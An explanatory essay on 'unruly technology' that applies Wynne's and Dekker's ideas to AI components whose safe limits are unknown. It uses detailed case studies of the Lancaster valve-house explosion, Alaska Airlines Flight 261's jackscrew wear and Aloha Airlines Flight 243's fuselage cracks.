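# Unruly technology and AI components whose safe operating limits are unknown

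## What Wynne and Dekker mean by unruly technology

Unruly technology is technology whose behaviour people don't understand well enough to derive its operating rules in advance, so they work the rules out while using it. The British sociologist Brian Wynne introduced the idea in his 1988 article *Unruly Technology*. In *Drifting into failure*, the safety researcher Sidney Dekker (2013) lists it among five features of organizations that slide slowly into disaster. Both write about working rules, meaning the limits, thresholds and procedures that operators actually follow, whatever the manual or theory prescribes. For example, mechanics have working rules about how much wear to tolerate in a part, and nurses have them about which alarms to go and check.

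The idea belongs to the social study of accidents, a field that took shape in the late 1970s. Downer (2010) recounts in *Anatomy of a Disaster* that the sociologist Barry Turner found a trail of unheeded warnings before the disasters he examined. Most researchers since then have asked why people miss such warnings. Wynne's article bears on an earlier problem, which is that people can recognize a warning only if they know how the technology should behave, and for much of the technology they run, they know this only from running it.

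The same difficulty arises with AI components, which are trained models that each do one job inside a larger system of people, software and equipment. For example, a model might detect pedestrians in a car's camera images or draft replies to a company's customers. Developers can measure how well a model performs on test cases, but they can seldom say where, outside those cases, it will stop performing well.

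### Rules that follow practice

Wynne's argument rests on the idea that nobody can tell from a rule alone how to apply it to every case. The rule's author had a limited number of cases in mind, and the next one always differs from them in some respect, so somebody has to decide whether the difference matters. For example, a mechanic told to replace a part that shows "excessive wear" has to judge what is excessive. Even with a numerical limit, the mechanic would still have to judge where and how to measure the wear.

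The point has a philosophical ancestry. Downer traces it from Wittgenstein's later work to the "finitist" writers of the 1960s and 1970s, David Bloor among them, who held that logic and experiment never completely settle a matter of fact. Sociologists then took this into engineering. They watched engineers extrapolate from a bench test to the real world, and from past performance to future performance, and found judgement at each of those joints. (Downer's own extension is the epistemic accident, which happens when a well-founded engineering belief proves false.)

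Operators do most of this judging, since they face the situations that the rule's author did not foresee. *Как объяснить технологические аварии* ("How to explain technological accidents"), by the sociologists Кузнецов and Руденко (2021), retells Wynne's example of an explosion at a water-pumping installation near Lancaster, in north-west England. In May 1984, methane exploded in an underground valve house and killed sixteen visitors. The gas had seeped from coal deposits into a large void that had formed in the tunnel, and collected there. When the pumps started, the water drove the gas into the valve house, where it caught fire from a source that investigators never identified.

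The washout valves were part of the explanation. The official procedure was to keep them shut and clear the silt with a full flush every few weeks. But each full flush muddied the river for days, and local anglers complained, so the operators left the valves open to let the silt drain slowly and continuously. This satisfied the anglers, but it was also a new working rule that only the operators knew about.

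Кузнецов and Руденко add that the experts who might have objected to the open valves did not know about the methane either, and could hardly have foreseen what a void in the tunnel would lead to. This makes it harder to blame the deaths simply on the operators' departure from the procedure. The procedure dealt with silt. If it also kept the tunnel safe from gas, it apparently did so by luck, and an operator who weighed it against the anglers' complaints could not have learned from it that they were risking anything worse than mud.

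Dekker quotes Wynne's general conclusion: "Practices do not follow rules, rather, rules follow evolving practices." Wynne means this to cover technology that is working well. In Downer's version of the same passage, Wynne maintains that all good ethnographic research on normally operating systems finds experts making uncertain judgements in situations with less structure than outsiders suppose. (Dekker's transcription has "expert" where Downer's has "uncertain". Downer's wording fits the argument better, because Wynne's point is that expertise does not remove the ambiguity.) This is a sweeping claim about the evidence, and the word "good" makes it hard to refute, since one could dismiss any study that found operators keeping to the manual by saying its author had not looked closely enough. The weaker claim, that working practice commonly goes beyond the written rule and then changes it, is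 enough to support most of what follows from the argument.

Different groups therefore end up with different rules. Wynne calls this contextual normalization. Each group that runs a technology adapts it to local demands until its own way of running it looks normal. Кузнецов and Руденко describe how an initially consistent set of rules breaks up in this way as engineers, operators and users each add their own rules in response to new circumstances. The technology can then contain contradictions that no one person is in a position to notice, and these may lead to accidents. Five years before the article, in *Technology as Cultural Process*, Wynne (1983) described a technology as a collection of distinct local cultures, each perhaps indispensable to it, which may communicate and coordinate badly. At Lancaster, for example, keeping a valve open was part of the operators' culture but not the designers'.

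Outsiders hear little of this. They are told that experts follow clear rules and that accidents happen when somebody deviates from them. After an accident, investigators who compare the manual with the practice will nearly always find a deviation, which seems to confirm this account. As Кузнецов and Руденко read Wynne, the practical harm is that companies learn to hide malfunctions and keep the lessons private, so outside institutions learn nothing from them. People who believe that the rules came first also do not know that they are taking part in an experiment. Wynne called technology "a form of large-scale, real time experiment" when he was looking back at the Chernobyl and Challenger disasters, according to *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology.

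### Dekker's use of the word

Dekker studies drift, a slow decline in which an organization makes many small decisions, each sensible at the time, that lead to a large accident. Unruly technology is one of drift's five features in his account. The others are scarcity and competition, small steps, sensitive dependence on initial conditions, and the contribution of the protective structure, by which he means that regulators, boards and safety committees can themselves contribute to an organization's failure.

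Dekker, citing Wynne, defines "unruly" as "disorderly and not amenable to discipline or control". Such technology brings an organization lasting uncertainty about how and when things may fail. Engineers may face this uncertainty even after modelling every part exhaustively, because the parts interact in surroundings that keep changing. Dekker's examples of things that people understood in isolation include a jackscrew and the Gaussian copula, a formula that banks used to price bundles of mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis.

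To explain how people write rules under these conditions, Dekker quotes the sociologist Peter Weingart: "Technical systems turn into models for themselves." Engineers ordinarily study a model, such as a small wing in a wind tunnel or a simulation, and apply the results to the real thing. Where no model is good enough, they have to observe the real thing at full scale, and they learn most when it malfunctions. A limit in the manual is then a summary of what has happened so far. Dekker adds that new observations do not automatically change a rule. Under pressure to keep operating, people ask for more data before changing anything, or play down in a meeting the data they already have, so a requirement can stay in place despite considerable evidence that it is wrong.

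Dekker advises managers to use unruly technology as "a tool for discovery" rather than see it as a half-finished product that needs more tweaking. Every small change in how people use it is a small experiment that is easy to reverse. *Drift Into Failure by Sidney Dekker*, a set of reader's notes on his 2011 book, lists two questions to ask about a surprising result: why it happened, and why anyone was surprised.

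Dekker recommends small steps, but he also lists them as part of how organizations drift, and he does not really resolve this difficulty. Leaving the washout valves open at Lancaster was a small step and easy to reverse, and while it lasted the only result people saw was a clear river, which was reassuring. A small step teaches people about safety only if they are measuring something that changes before an accident happens. Dekker's advice is good where such a measure exists, but without one it is hard to tell an organization that is discovering things from one that is drifting.

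Dekker uses "unruly" differently from Wynne. In the 1988 article, Wynne makes a claim about all working technology. Dekker writes that "many" technologies are unruly and includes unruliness in a list of five features that are supposed to mark out organizations heading for trouble, which makes it a risk factor that some systems have. Wynne also uses the word to describe how people at work relate to their rules, while Dekker uses it to describe the technology itself as disorderly. Кузнецов and Руденко keep Wynne's sense by translating the word with a Russian coinage that means roughly "not conforming to rules".

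Dekker has a reason to make the change, though he may not have noticed making it. If every technology is unruly, unruliness cannot explain why one organization drifts and another does not. But a risk factor should come with a way to tell who has it and how much, and Dekker offers no scale. Wynne's version better explains who writes the rules and how, while any claim that one kind of technology is more unruly than another depends on Dekker's.

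### The safe operating envelope

Working rules are meant to keep a component inside its safe operating envelope, the set of conditions and uses within which people can rely on it not to cause harm. The margin is the distance between present use and the edge of that envelope. The usual account of how organizations use up their margin comes from the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who published it in 1997. The course text *Rasmussen and practical drift* summarizes his account by describing an organization that moves within a space with three boundaries. The organization fails financially and shuts down if it crosses the economic boundary, overburdens people and equipment if it crosses the workload boundary, and has accidents if it crosses the safety boundary.

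People feel two of these boundaries all the time. Managers under competitive pressure look for savings, which moves the work away from the economic boundary. Workers look for ways to do the job with less effort, which moves it away from the workload boundary. Both tend to move the organization towards the safety boundary, and the drift continues unless somebody takes responsibility for resisting it.

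The safety boundary is the hardest one for people inside the organization to see. Dekker attributes this partly to uneven feedback, because managers find out quickly whether a decision saved money but find it much harder to quantify how much safety they gave up. *Rasmussen and practical drift* adds that accidents are so rare, and depend on such unexpected combinations of events, that operators have little information about where the boundary is. The boundary also moves, for instance when the organization changes or adopts new equipment.

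A clean record is weak evidence that a component is safe. Suppose that each use carries the same unknown probability *p* of an accident, independently of the other uses. The chance of getting through *n* uses without an accident is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Values of *p* that make this chance smaller than 5 per cent are hard to reconcile with a clean record, and solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a *p* of about 3/*n*. A thousand uses without an accident therefore rule out, at that level of confidence, only accident rates above roughly one in 330. The space shuttle's managers had twenty-four flights to go on before the Challenger accident, fourteen of them with damage to the O-ring seals in the booster rockets. By the same formula, twenty-four flights without a disaster are compatible with a disaster rate of nearly 12 per cent. The calculation also assumes that conditions stayed the same throughout, which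 is not true in an organization that is drifting.

Not every departure from the manual reduces the safety margin. *Rasmussen and practical drift* quotes an earlier remark of Dekker's that safe outcomes may have as many deviations behind them as accidents do. It also quotes the view of Erik Hollnagel, another safety researcher, that variation in how people work is normally a drift towards success, as they learn to handle what the procedure left out. This is a serious objection to measuring danger by counting deviations. But the boundary remains invisible, because a practice drifting towards success and one drifting towards failure produce the same uneventful record until an accident happens.

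### Three properties of AI components

Wynne's remark about rules applies almost literally to machine learning, a connection Jack Stilgoe made in 2018 in *Machine learning, social learning and the governance of self-driving cars*. In conventional software, a programmer writes instructions of the form "if this, then that". Driving involves too many situations to write down, so engineers train a neural network on a very large collection of examples. The training extracts patterns that serve as rules, though no person wrote them. The people who deploy the network then have to write working rules for when to trust it, when to switch it off and what to check by hand.

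Opacity, stochastic output and frequent retraining in these components affect how well people can do that. A component may have one of these properties without the others.

A component is opaque when people cannot tell by examining it why it produces the output it does. Stilgoe takes three causes of opacity from the sociologist Jenna Burrell. Companies keep code and data secret for commercial reasons, systems with many authors grow so complicated that the authors themselves lose track of them, and applying an algorithm to a large dataset adds complexity of its own. Secrecy does not prevent a company from examining its own model, but the complexity remains. When Google's software put offensive labels on photographs of black people, the company's own engineers could not find the fault. Investigators of a fatal 2016 crash involving a Tesla on its Autopilot software had enough data, according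 to Issues in Science and Technology, to establish that the car had not detected the truck in front of it, but not enough to establish why. These cases are about a decade old and researchers have since built better instruments for looking inside neural networks, so opacity is best thought of as a matter of degree. To the extent that it persists, users are in the position Weingart described, in which the only adequate model of the system is the running system itself.

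Output is stochastic when the same input can lead to different outputs. Language models usually work this way because the model computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text, and the software around it picks one at random according to those probabilities. An operator who gets a good result from one try has learned only that success is possible, and would have to repeat the identical task many times to learn how often it fails. Many other AI components, such as trained image classifiers, are not ordinarily stochastic. A classifier of this kind gives the same label to the same image every time, so if it is unruly, the cause is something other than random output.

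Frequent retraining means that developers keep replacing the component with a version trained on more or different data. Issues in Science and Technology describes how Tesla used data from millions of miles driven by its customers' cars to upgrade the software in all of them at regular intervals. Unlike other product revisions, retraining meant to improve one behaviour can alter others that the developer didn't intend to change, and because the component is opaque, nobody can list which ones. In the arithmetic of clean records, a new version moves *n* back towards zero. How far depends on how closely the new version resembles the old one, and users are badly placed to judge that.

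A change in the world can also bring a model to the edge of its safe operating envelope, even if nobody has altered its code or settings. Such a change can cause distribution shift, a difference between the data developers used to build or test a model and the data it receives in use. Let *x* be an input, *y* its correct answer, and *P*(*x*, *y*) the probability of that pair occurring. A test measures the model's average error over pairs drawn from *P*test(*x*, *y*), and the result applies to actual use only to the extent that *P*use(*x*, *y*) is similar. Since *P*(*x*, *y*) = *P*(*x*)*P*(*y* | *x*), a shift can occur in either factor. Snow on road signs changes *P*(*x*), the mix of inputs that a sign-reading model receives. A new highway code that gives an old sign a new meaning changes *P*(*y* | *x*), the correct answer to an input the model has received many times.

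A component can also exceed its safe limits without any outward warning. A sign-reading model given a picture unlike anything in its training data returns a label in the same format as its earlier correct ones, whereas a bearing that runs beyond its limits gets hot, and a mechanic can feel the heat.

### A measure for "extreme"

The main objection to calling AI components an extreme case of unruly technology comes from Wynne's own argument. If every working technology is unruly, including waterworks, then the label doesn't distinguish one technology from another, and "extreme" only adds emphasis until someone proposes a way to measure unruliness. Кузнецов and Руденко take the universal claim further and define technology, with some irony, as a socially organized system for producing accidents, which would cover AI components along with every other technology.

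Even if all technology is unruly, some of it can be more unruly than the rest, just as every material conducts heat but copper conducts far more than wood. Nobody has a single number for unruliness, and there probably isn't one, but people can observe several of its ingredients. These include how much of a component's working rule people could have derived beforehand and how long what they learn about it remains true.

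The comparison may not be entirely unfavorable to AI, because in one respect a trained model is easier to learn about than most machinery. Developers can copy it exactly, run the copies through an enormous number of trials, and store every input and output. Nobody could do that with the tunnel at Lancaster. Кузнецов and Руденко mention that Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, simulates millions of possible road situations as well as driving on real streets. But a simulator contains only the kinds of situation that somebody thought to build into it, and Waymo still regards real driving as a source of critical data.

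Deciding whether AI components are extreme therefore requires comparing cases, and it helps to ask the same four questions about each one. The Lancaster explosion can serve as a trial case.

- Who wrote the working rule? At Lancaster the operators did, and since nobody else knew of it, nobody else could object. The answer indicates whose knowledge went into the limit and whose was missing.
- What evidence moved it? The anglers complained about mud. That was sound evidence about a cost of the official procedure, and it had no bearing on whether the alternative was safe.
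- What showed the margin? Nothing did. The operators could see how clear the river was, but the danger depended on gas in a void underground, and the experts did not know about the gas.
- How long did the component stay the same? The operators changed their way of running the installation and did not replace it with another, so that in principle their experience could accumulate. If a developer replaces a model every few months, its users may have a careful record of how a model behaves that is no longer in service.

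## The MD-80 jackscrew: a maintenance limit revised by experience

Dekker's main example of drift is the crash of Alaska Airlines Flight 261, an MD-83 airliner flying from Puerto Vallarta in Mexico to San Francisco and Seattle. On 31 January 2000 it dived into the Pacific off California, and all 88 people on board died. The threads of a bronze nut in the tail had worn so thin that they gave way. The fullest account is the NTSB's *Loss of Control and Impact with Pacific Ocean, Alaska Airlines Flight 261* (2003). (The NTSB, or National Transportation Safety Board, investigates transport accidents in the United States.)

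The case is a hard test for the idea of unruly technology because a nut on a screw is one of the simplest mechanisms, and mechanics could measure how worn the nut was.

### How the nut holds the tail

The MD-83 belongs to the MD-80 family, which carries its horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, on top of the fin. The stabilizer is about 40 feet long. It pivots on two hinges near its rear edge, and a single jackscrew holds the front. The jackscrew is a steel screw that hangs from the stabilizer and passes through a nut on the fin. When an electric motor turns the screw, it climbs or descends through the nut and takes the front of the stabilizer with it, which pitches the aircraft's nose down or up. (Dekker, in *Why we need new accident models*, has the nut travelling along the screw, but investigators found the nut still in its place on the fin.)

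In normal flight the nut's threads carry a load of 4,000 or 5,000 pounds. The screw is hardened steel and the nut a softer aluminium bronze, so nearly all the wear occurs in the nut, as the designers intended. The rate of wear depends heavily on grease. In laboratory tests for the NTSB, bronze rubbing on steel without grease wore up to ten times faster than with the usual grease. Old, dirty or very cold grease made little difference. The tests also found no evidence that wear was increased by a new brand of grease, which Alaska had adopted in 1997 before the manufacturer had finished testing it.

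The nut's threads, when new, could take more than fifteen times the design load. The aircraft's certification papers covered a broken screw, the failure of one of the nut's two thread spirals, and even the loss of 90 per cent of the nut's threads, but not the loss of all of them. The earlier DC-8 had two jackscrews. For the DC-9, from which the MD-80 descends, Douglas used one, with a tube inside the screw as a backup. The tube could take over if the screw broke, but it still depended on the nut.

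Wear did not count as a failure mode, either. An engineer from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, testified that a safety analysis of a wearing part was impossible because the data did not exist. The FAA presumed that maintenance would deal with wear, which left the aircraft's operators to find out how fast the nut wore and how often to inspect it.

On the day of the accident, the stabilizer jammed during the climb. The crew flew on for more than two hours and decided to divert to Los Angeles. Albright (2014), a pilot, quotes the investigators' conclusion that the main trim motor then overcame the jam, which let the screw pull up through the nut. The crew recovered from the first dive, but about ten minutes later the aircraft dived again, and they could not regain control.

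### Rules for a wearing part

When the DC-9 entered service in 1965, Douglas expected its jackscrew to last 30,000 flight hours and recommended no regular inspections for wear. The DC-8's nuts had worn by about 0.001 inch per 1,000 hours, and Douglas monitored a sample of DC-9s to see whether their nuts would wear at the same rate. In February 1967 the company listed six jackscrews that had flown between 2,200 and 4,086 hours. The NTSB calculated that they had worn at 0.0056 to 0.0073 inch per 1,000 hours, around six or seven times the expected rate.

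Douglas ran jackscrews in a test rig, changed the heat treatment of the screw, and introduced a working rule that mechanics should measure the end play and replace the assembly if it exceeded 0.040 inch. End play is how far the screw can move up and down in the nut without turning. A new assembly has between 0.003 and 0.010 inch. To measure end play, a mechanic fits a tool called a restraining fixture to the stabilizer, tightens it to reverse the load on the screw, and reads the movement off a dial.

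The limit left a large margin of strength. Douglas chose it after finding that 0.040 inch of play would not make the tail flutter or cause other structural problems. A manager at Boeing, which absorbed Douglas's successor, McDonnell Douglas, in 1997, later testified that a nut with that much play was still ten times stronger than its maximum design load required. Even at 0.080 inch, he said, it would be five times stronger. The rule had a sound engineering basis, but Douglas wrote it only because the first year of service had contradicted the original estimate, much as Wynne would have expected.

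Airlines kept finding nuts that wore quickly. In 1984 McDonnell Douglas told airlines about three assemblies that had worn out in under 6,000 hours. Two had dry grease, and the company blamed poor lubrication. In 1990 another airline reported a nut that had exceeded the wear limit after 5,780 hours. This time McDonnell Douglas surveyed its customers and found average wear rates close to the prediction, at 0.0011 inch per 1,000 hours for the DC-9 and 0.0013 for the MD-80. In 1991 it told airlines that the nut was not typical and again recommended lubrication every 600 hours.

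The survey could easily have misled people. An average can look normal even when a few jackscrews wear at six times the normal rate, and the company published no figures for individual aircraft. The DC-9 operators also lubricated every 1,329 hours on average, more than twice the recommended interval, with no apparent harm. A reader who accepted this result could reasonably have concluded that the jackscrew needed less grease than its makers thought.

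The maintenance intervals lengthened over the years. The original 1964 specification called for lubrication every 300 to 350 flight hours, but by the time of the accident Alaska was lubricating every eight months, or about every 2,550 hours. Douglas first recommended an end-play check every 3,600 hours, and the manufacturer later extended this to 7,200 hours or 30 months, whichever came first. Alaska applied only the 30-month limit, and because it flew its aircraft more than the guidance assumed, its interval reached about 9,550 hours.

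These intervals were lengthened without a study of jackscrews. The industry group that extended the recommended lubrication interval to 3,600 hours treated it as one item in a large package of maintenance tasks. It did not consider the earlier recommendation of 600 to 900 hours, and nobody consulted Boeing's design engineers. When Alaska Airlines lengthened the interval between its major checks in 1996, it reviewed the faults that mechanics had written up on five aircraft. But mechanics did not have to record an end-play reading that was within limits, so the records that the airline used to justify less frequent checks would not have shown a nut with 0.039 inch of end play.

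Greasing practice varied from one base to another, as one would expect from Wynne's contextual normalization. An Oakland mechanic told investigators that he pumped grease into the nut until it bulged out, then brushed plenty more onto the screw. The San Francisco mechanic who last lubricated the accident aircraft, in September 1999, answered "I don't" when asked how he judged when to stop pumping. He thought the job took about an hour, while Boeing estimated four and a half person-hours.

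Even the Oakland mechanic's sign that the nut was full, grease coming out of its top, was unreliable. In a test supervised by the NTSB, grease pumped into the fitting came out of the top after reaching only the top six or seven threads, so the mechanic could not tell whether it had reached the lower ones.

### The reading at the limit

The accident aircraft had its last end-play check at Oakland in September 1997, after 17,699 flight hours. On 27 September a mechanic and an inspector measured 0.040 inch, exactly the limit, and the day shift planned to replace the nut. Three days later the lead mechanic on the night shift crossed out the plan and ordered a re-check. A different mechanic and inspector measured 0.033 inch five times in a row, and the aircraft went back into service on 2 October.

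The rules for a reading at the limit were clearer than Dekker suggests, at least on whether the aircraft could fly. Alaska's work card required end play "between .003 and .040 inch" and made readings "in excess of" those figures a cause for replacement. The lead mechanic took this to mean that 0.040 was acceptable and that nobody should have written up a fault. He was probably right about the wording. In 2000 Boeing changed it to "not more than 0.040", which matches his interpretation.

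The inspector told investigators that 0.040 was right on the edge, and asked how much further the nut had to go when nobody would check it again for another two years. The rule limited wear but took no account of the time until the next check. When Douglas recommended checks every 3,600 hours, a nut that passed at exactly 0.040 inch would have reached about 0.044 by the next check, at the expected rate. With checks every 9,550 hours, it would reach almost 0.050. Different people had revised the interval without revisiting the limit, although the right limit depended on the interval.

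Even if the more favourable reading of 0.033 inch was correct, and the nut wore at exactly the rate the manufacturer predicted, its end play would have reached about 0.043 inch by the next scheduled check, which was over the limit. Anyone at Oakland could have worked this out with simple arithmetic. The nut was strong enough that this much wear would not have been dangerous in itself, but it would have been a good reason to check sooner.

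The actual wear was far worse. The aircraft crashed 8,885 flight hours after the September 1997 check. At the expected rate of 0.001 inch per 1,000 hours, the nut would have lost about 0.009 inch in that time. Its threads were about 0.15 inch thick when new, and the strips of thread that investigators found wrapped around the screw measured 0.0131 and 0.0174 inch at their sheared edges, so the nut had lost roughly 0.133 to 0.137 inch over its life. It had lost 0.026 to 0.033 inch of this by the check, depending on which reading is correct and assuming an end play of 0.007 inch when new, the figure the NTSB uses where no record exists. The other 0.100 to 0.111 inch wore away between the check and the crash, at a rate of 0.011 to 0.013 inch per 1,000 hours.

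By this calculation, the nut wore more than eleven times as fast as predicted. The estimate is rough because the strips had deformed and the thicknesses come from different parts of the thread, but no plausible correction would bring the estimated wear near the predicted 0.009 inch.

Up to September 1997 the nut had worn at 0.0015 to 0.0019 inch per 1,000 hours, which is fast but not alarming. The rate then rose at least sixfold. A graph of the end-play readings from 1993, 1995 and 1997 would have suggested that the nut needed watching, but it would not have predicted the faster wear. An earlier check would have helped much more. If the wear after 1997 was steady, a check after 3,600 hours would have found about 0.08 inch of end play, twice the limit, while the nut was still about five times as strong as it needed to be. Alaska's next check was due about two months after the crash.

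### How good the measurement was

The two readings at Oakland, taken three days apart, differ by 0.007 inch. That equals 7,000 hours of wear at the expected rate, so at least one reading was badly inaccurate.

After the accident the FAA required a check every 2,000 hours and made airlines report the results, which gave the NTSB 3,174 readings from 1,493 aircraft. A nut should wear by only about 0.002 inch in 2,000 hours, so the correlation between an aircraft's successive readings should be close to 1. It was 0.55 between the first and second readings and 0.42 between the second and third. Readings taken on the aircraft also correlated poorly (0.44) with later readings taken on a workbench. The reading on the aircraft was higher in 45 of 64 cases, so the errors tended to be on the safe side.

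Repeating the check, as the Oakland mechanics did, guards against only some errors. Days after the crash, mechanics checked another Alaska aircraft three times with the fixture tightened to 275 inch-pounds and got 0.051 to 0.053 inch. At 250 inch-pounds, also within the permitted range, they got 0.082 inch all three times. In 2002 mechanics at Oakland got 0.001 inch about eight times in a row, apparently because they had tightened the fixture in the wrong direction. Five matching readings of 0.033 inch are therefore weak evidence that the end play was 0.033 inch.

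The tool may have contributed too, since some fixtures that Alaska made itself gave readings up to about 0.005 inch lower than Boeing's. But the airline owned only one fixture in 1997, which it says was a Douglas part, and by the time of the investigation that fixture was no longer in a condition to be tested.

The NTSB concluded that this much error made the check's usefulness doubtful unless one also knew how fast the nut was wearing and how thin its threads could get before they failed. That is fair for a nut wearing at the expected rate, because it loses less between checks than the error in the measurement. But the accident nut lost about a tenth of an inch, many times the difference between the two Oakland readings, so even a crude check could have detected the wear if someone had made it in time.

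### Dekker's explanation and the NTSB's

The NTSB attributes the crash to excessive wear caused by Alaska's insufficient lubrication. The contributing factors it lists are the longer intervals between lubrications and between end-play checks, the FAA's approval of those intervals, and the lack of a fail-safe mechanism in case the nut lost all its threads.

Dekker regards such findings as a list of faults visible only afterwards. In his account, the jackscrew was "uncertain technology" despite its apparent simplicity. Committees of manufacturers, airlines and regulators set the intervals on incomplete information, and each extension departed only slightly from a norm that seemed to be working. Mechanics greased the part at night from the basket of a lift truck, barely able to see it, and did not report this because they had always done it that way.

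The physical evidence strongly favours the NTSB's explanation of why the nut wore out. Investigators found no grease on the nut's working surfaces and a dry, claylike residue where its grease passage met the threads. Their laboratory tests produced fast wear only without lubrication. The manufacturer had already warned about the danger of poor lubrication in 1967 and 1984, and Alaska had a copy of the 1991 letter. Alaska's longer lubrication interval made any lapse more serious. One missed lubrication leaves the nut without fresh grease for 1,200 hours on a 600-hour schedule, compared with about 5,100 hours on Alaska's.

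The best evidence for Dekker's word "uncertain" comes from other aircraft. In February 2000 Hawaiian Airlines removed a jackscrew that had worn at 0.0147 inch per 1,000 hours, even faster than the estimate for Flight 261, although the airline lubricated its jackscrews every 1,000 hours. The grease contained grit of the kind Hawaiian used to blast corrosion off its aircraft. On the larger MD-11, a badly finished screw surface made nuts wear out early. People learned about these causes from worn parts in service, and nobody could have used the drawings to derive a reliable wear rate for every aircraft.

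He is also right that the crash did not result from a single night's poor maintenance. Within days of the crash, inspectors found two more Alaska jackscrews with about 0.05 inch of end play after only about 10,000 hours. This suggests that the airline routinely greased its jackscrews inadequately, which fits the NTSB's finding as well as it fits his.

Dekker goes too far when he writes that "No rules were violated". This may be true of the intervals, which the FAA accepted. But the nut had no grease, so somebody skipped the lubrication or did it badly, and Alaska changed its grease without the approval its own procedures required. A federal investigation into allegations of falsified maintenance records at Oakland ended in 2001 without charges against the airline. Dekker also claims that in very safe systems ordinary work precedes accidents, rather than incidents, which fits this case badly.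 The manufacturer had reports of worn-out nuts going back to 1966. Alaska replaced three jackscrews in 1999, its first such replacements, and two of them were over the limit.

The two explanations compete less than Dekker suggests. The NTSB better explains why the nut failed, while Dekker explains why so many competent people let the intervals grow. The NTSB's point about design also matters to his argument, because with a single nut and no backup, people had to know the margin. If a second jackscrew had been there to hold the stabilizer, they could have misjudged the wear rate and discovered the error through a repair rather than a crash.

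The aviation industry could have learned how quickly jackscrew nuts wore in service. Nobody could predict how fast a particular nut would wear, but the wear built up over thousands of hours, and a mechanic could measure it with a dial gauge. The basic design stayed in service for decades on more than 2,300 aircraft, so experience with one jackscrew was relevant to others. For most of that time, airlines took readings but didn't have to keep them. After the FAA told airlines to send in their readings, it took about two years to collect the 3,174 that the NTSB analysed.

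## Aloha Airlines Flight 243: a tested safety limit that was wrong

Before Aloha Airlines Flight 243, Boeing's engineers had worked out and tested a safety limit with the regulator's approval, but the limit was wrong. Downer uses the accident as his main example of an engineering belief that was well founded but false. It differs from Flight 261, where a part wore out under rules that manufacturers and airlines had revised several times while the aircraft were in service.

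On 28 April 1988 the aircraft, a Boeing 737, left Hilo on a short flight between Hawaiian islands. At 24,000 feet an 18-foot strip of the fuselage tore away, leaving first-class passengers strapped to their seats in the open air. The wind swept the senior flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, out of the cabin to her death, and 65 people were injured. The pilots could still control the aircraft and landed it at Kahului, although no large airliner had survived so much structural damage before.

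### Panels, straps and a 40-inch limit

On every flight, an airliner's skin stretches as the cabin is pressurized and relaxes again after landing. Over many flights, this causes metal fatigue, a gradual weakening that ends in cracks. Boeing's engineers expected the cracks to grow slowly enough for inspectors to find them at routine checks.

They also expected that a crack inspectors missed would do little harm. Reinforcing strips called tear straps divided the skin into panels 10 inches square. A spreading crack was supposed to turn when it reached a strap, so that a single panel would flap open and let the air out in a controlled way. The crew would know at once that something was wrong, and the rest of the fuselage would hold.

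The design allowed for cracks of up to 40 inches. Boeing based this figure on the worst damage its engineers thought likely, which was a broken engine blade ripping through the cabin wall. (Downer has a 40-inch crack crossing two panels, which does not fit panels 10 inches wide. He may be counting larger sections of the fuselage.)

The damage on Flight 243 began in the glued joints of the aircraft's skin. On early 737s, workers bonded the sheets of the skin with an epoxy tape that they had to keep refrigerated until it was in place. The bond was weaker if the tape was so cold that it collected moisture or so warm that it began to set early. Salt water got into the gaps, corroded the aluminium and forced the sheets apart. This put extra stress on the rivets, and tiny cracks formed around the rivet holes.

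Engineers knew about such cracks, which they call multiple site damage, and did not consider them a serious danger. They believed that no crack could grow from an invisible size to 40 inches between two inspections. This may well have been true of any single crack, but these cracks lay in a row and could join.

Suppose, for illustration, that the rivets are an inch apart and that a 0.4-inch crack has grown from each side of every hole. An inspector who measures the cracks one by one finds none close to 40 inches, yet only a sliver of sound metal remains between each hole and the next. If one sliver breaks, its neighbours have to carry its load and may break too, so the row can turn into one long crack almost at once. The tear straps could have diverted a single crack arriving from one side, but they could do little when the skin was already cracked along the whole line. The NTSB concluded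 that numerous fatigue cracks had linked up quickly in this way.

The length of the longest crack was therefore a poor measure of the fuselage's safety margin. The MD-80's mechanics had a crude gauge, but it measured the right thing. An inspector who measured each of Flight 243's cracks perfectly could still have thought the fuselage was far from its limit.

### What the tests left out

Boeing had tested both of its beliefs. To check the tear straps, engineers drove two 15-inch blades into a fully pressurized section of fuselage. The holes were shorter than 40 inches, and the skin flapped open safely. To check for fatigue, they pressurized and depressurized half a fuselage section 150,000 times, twice the number of flights they intended the aircraft to make, and no major cracks appeared. They later bought and tested an old airframe, which also behaved as their calculations predicted.

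These results were all correct. The engineers used blades because they thought an engine blade would cause the largest rupture, so the test did not cover ruptures with other causes. They counted pressure cycles because they thought cycles determined fatigue. Flight 243's aircraft had flown a great many cycles on its short routes, but it was also nineteen years old, had spent its time in warm, salty air, and had defective bonding. The test section was new, dry and properly bonded, and even the old airframe had sound bonding and had not flown in Hawaii.

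In *The Aviation Paradox*, Downer (2017) calls this difficulty the problem of relevance, a term from philosophy. A test has to resemble real use in every respect that matters, but testers have to decide which respects matter using the same theory they are trying to test. They can correct for differences they have thought of. For example, regulators test jet engines by firing birds into them from a cannon, and insist on freshly killed birds because thawed ones have lost moisture. Experts still argue about the species, number and speed of the birds.

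More testing reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Boeing could have tested a badly bonded fuselage in salt spray if anyone had thought that combination mattered, but it could not have spent two decades testing every combination of flaw, climate and age before selling an aircraft.

The same problem limits what developers can do about distribution shift. They can compare the data a model receives in use with the data they tested it on, but only on attributes that someone has recorded. A hospital that records its patients' ages will notice if their average age rises. If it doesn't record which scanner produced each image, it may not notice that a new scanner has changed the images in a way that affects the model.

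### Normal and epistemic accidents

Before Downer, the best-known argument that some accidents are unavoidable came from the sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984). He used the term "normal accident" for a disaster that arises when several trivial failures happen to combine. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, moisture from a blocked water filter tripped valves that fed the cooling system. Backup valves were closed, and a tag hid the light that showed they were closed. A relief valve then malfunctioned while its indicator gave a false reading. Such faults are common, and none would have stood out beforehand as a warning.

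Perrow expected such accidents in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, many parts affect one another in unfamiliar ways that operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, effects spread quickly and automatically, so nobody has time to intervene. Universities are complex but loosely coupled, so a failure in the sociology department does not immediately disable the physics department.

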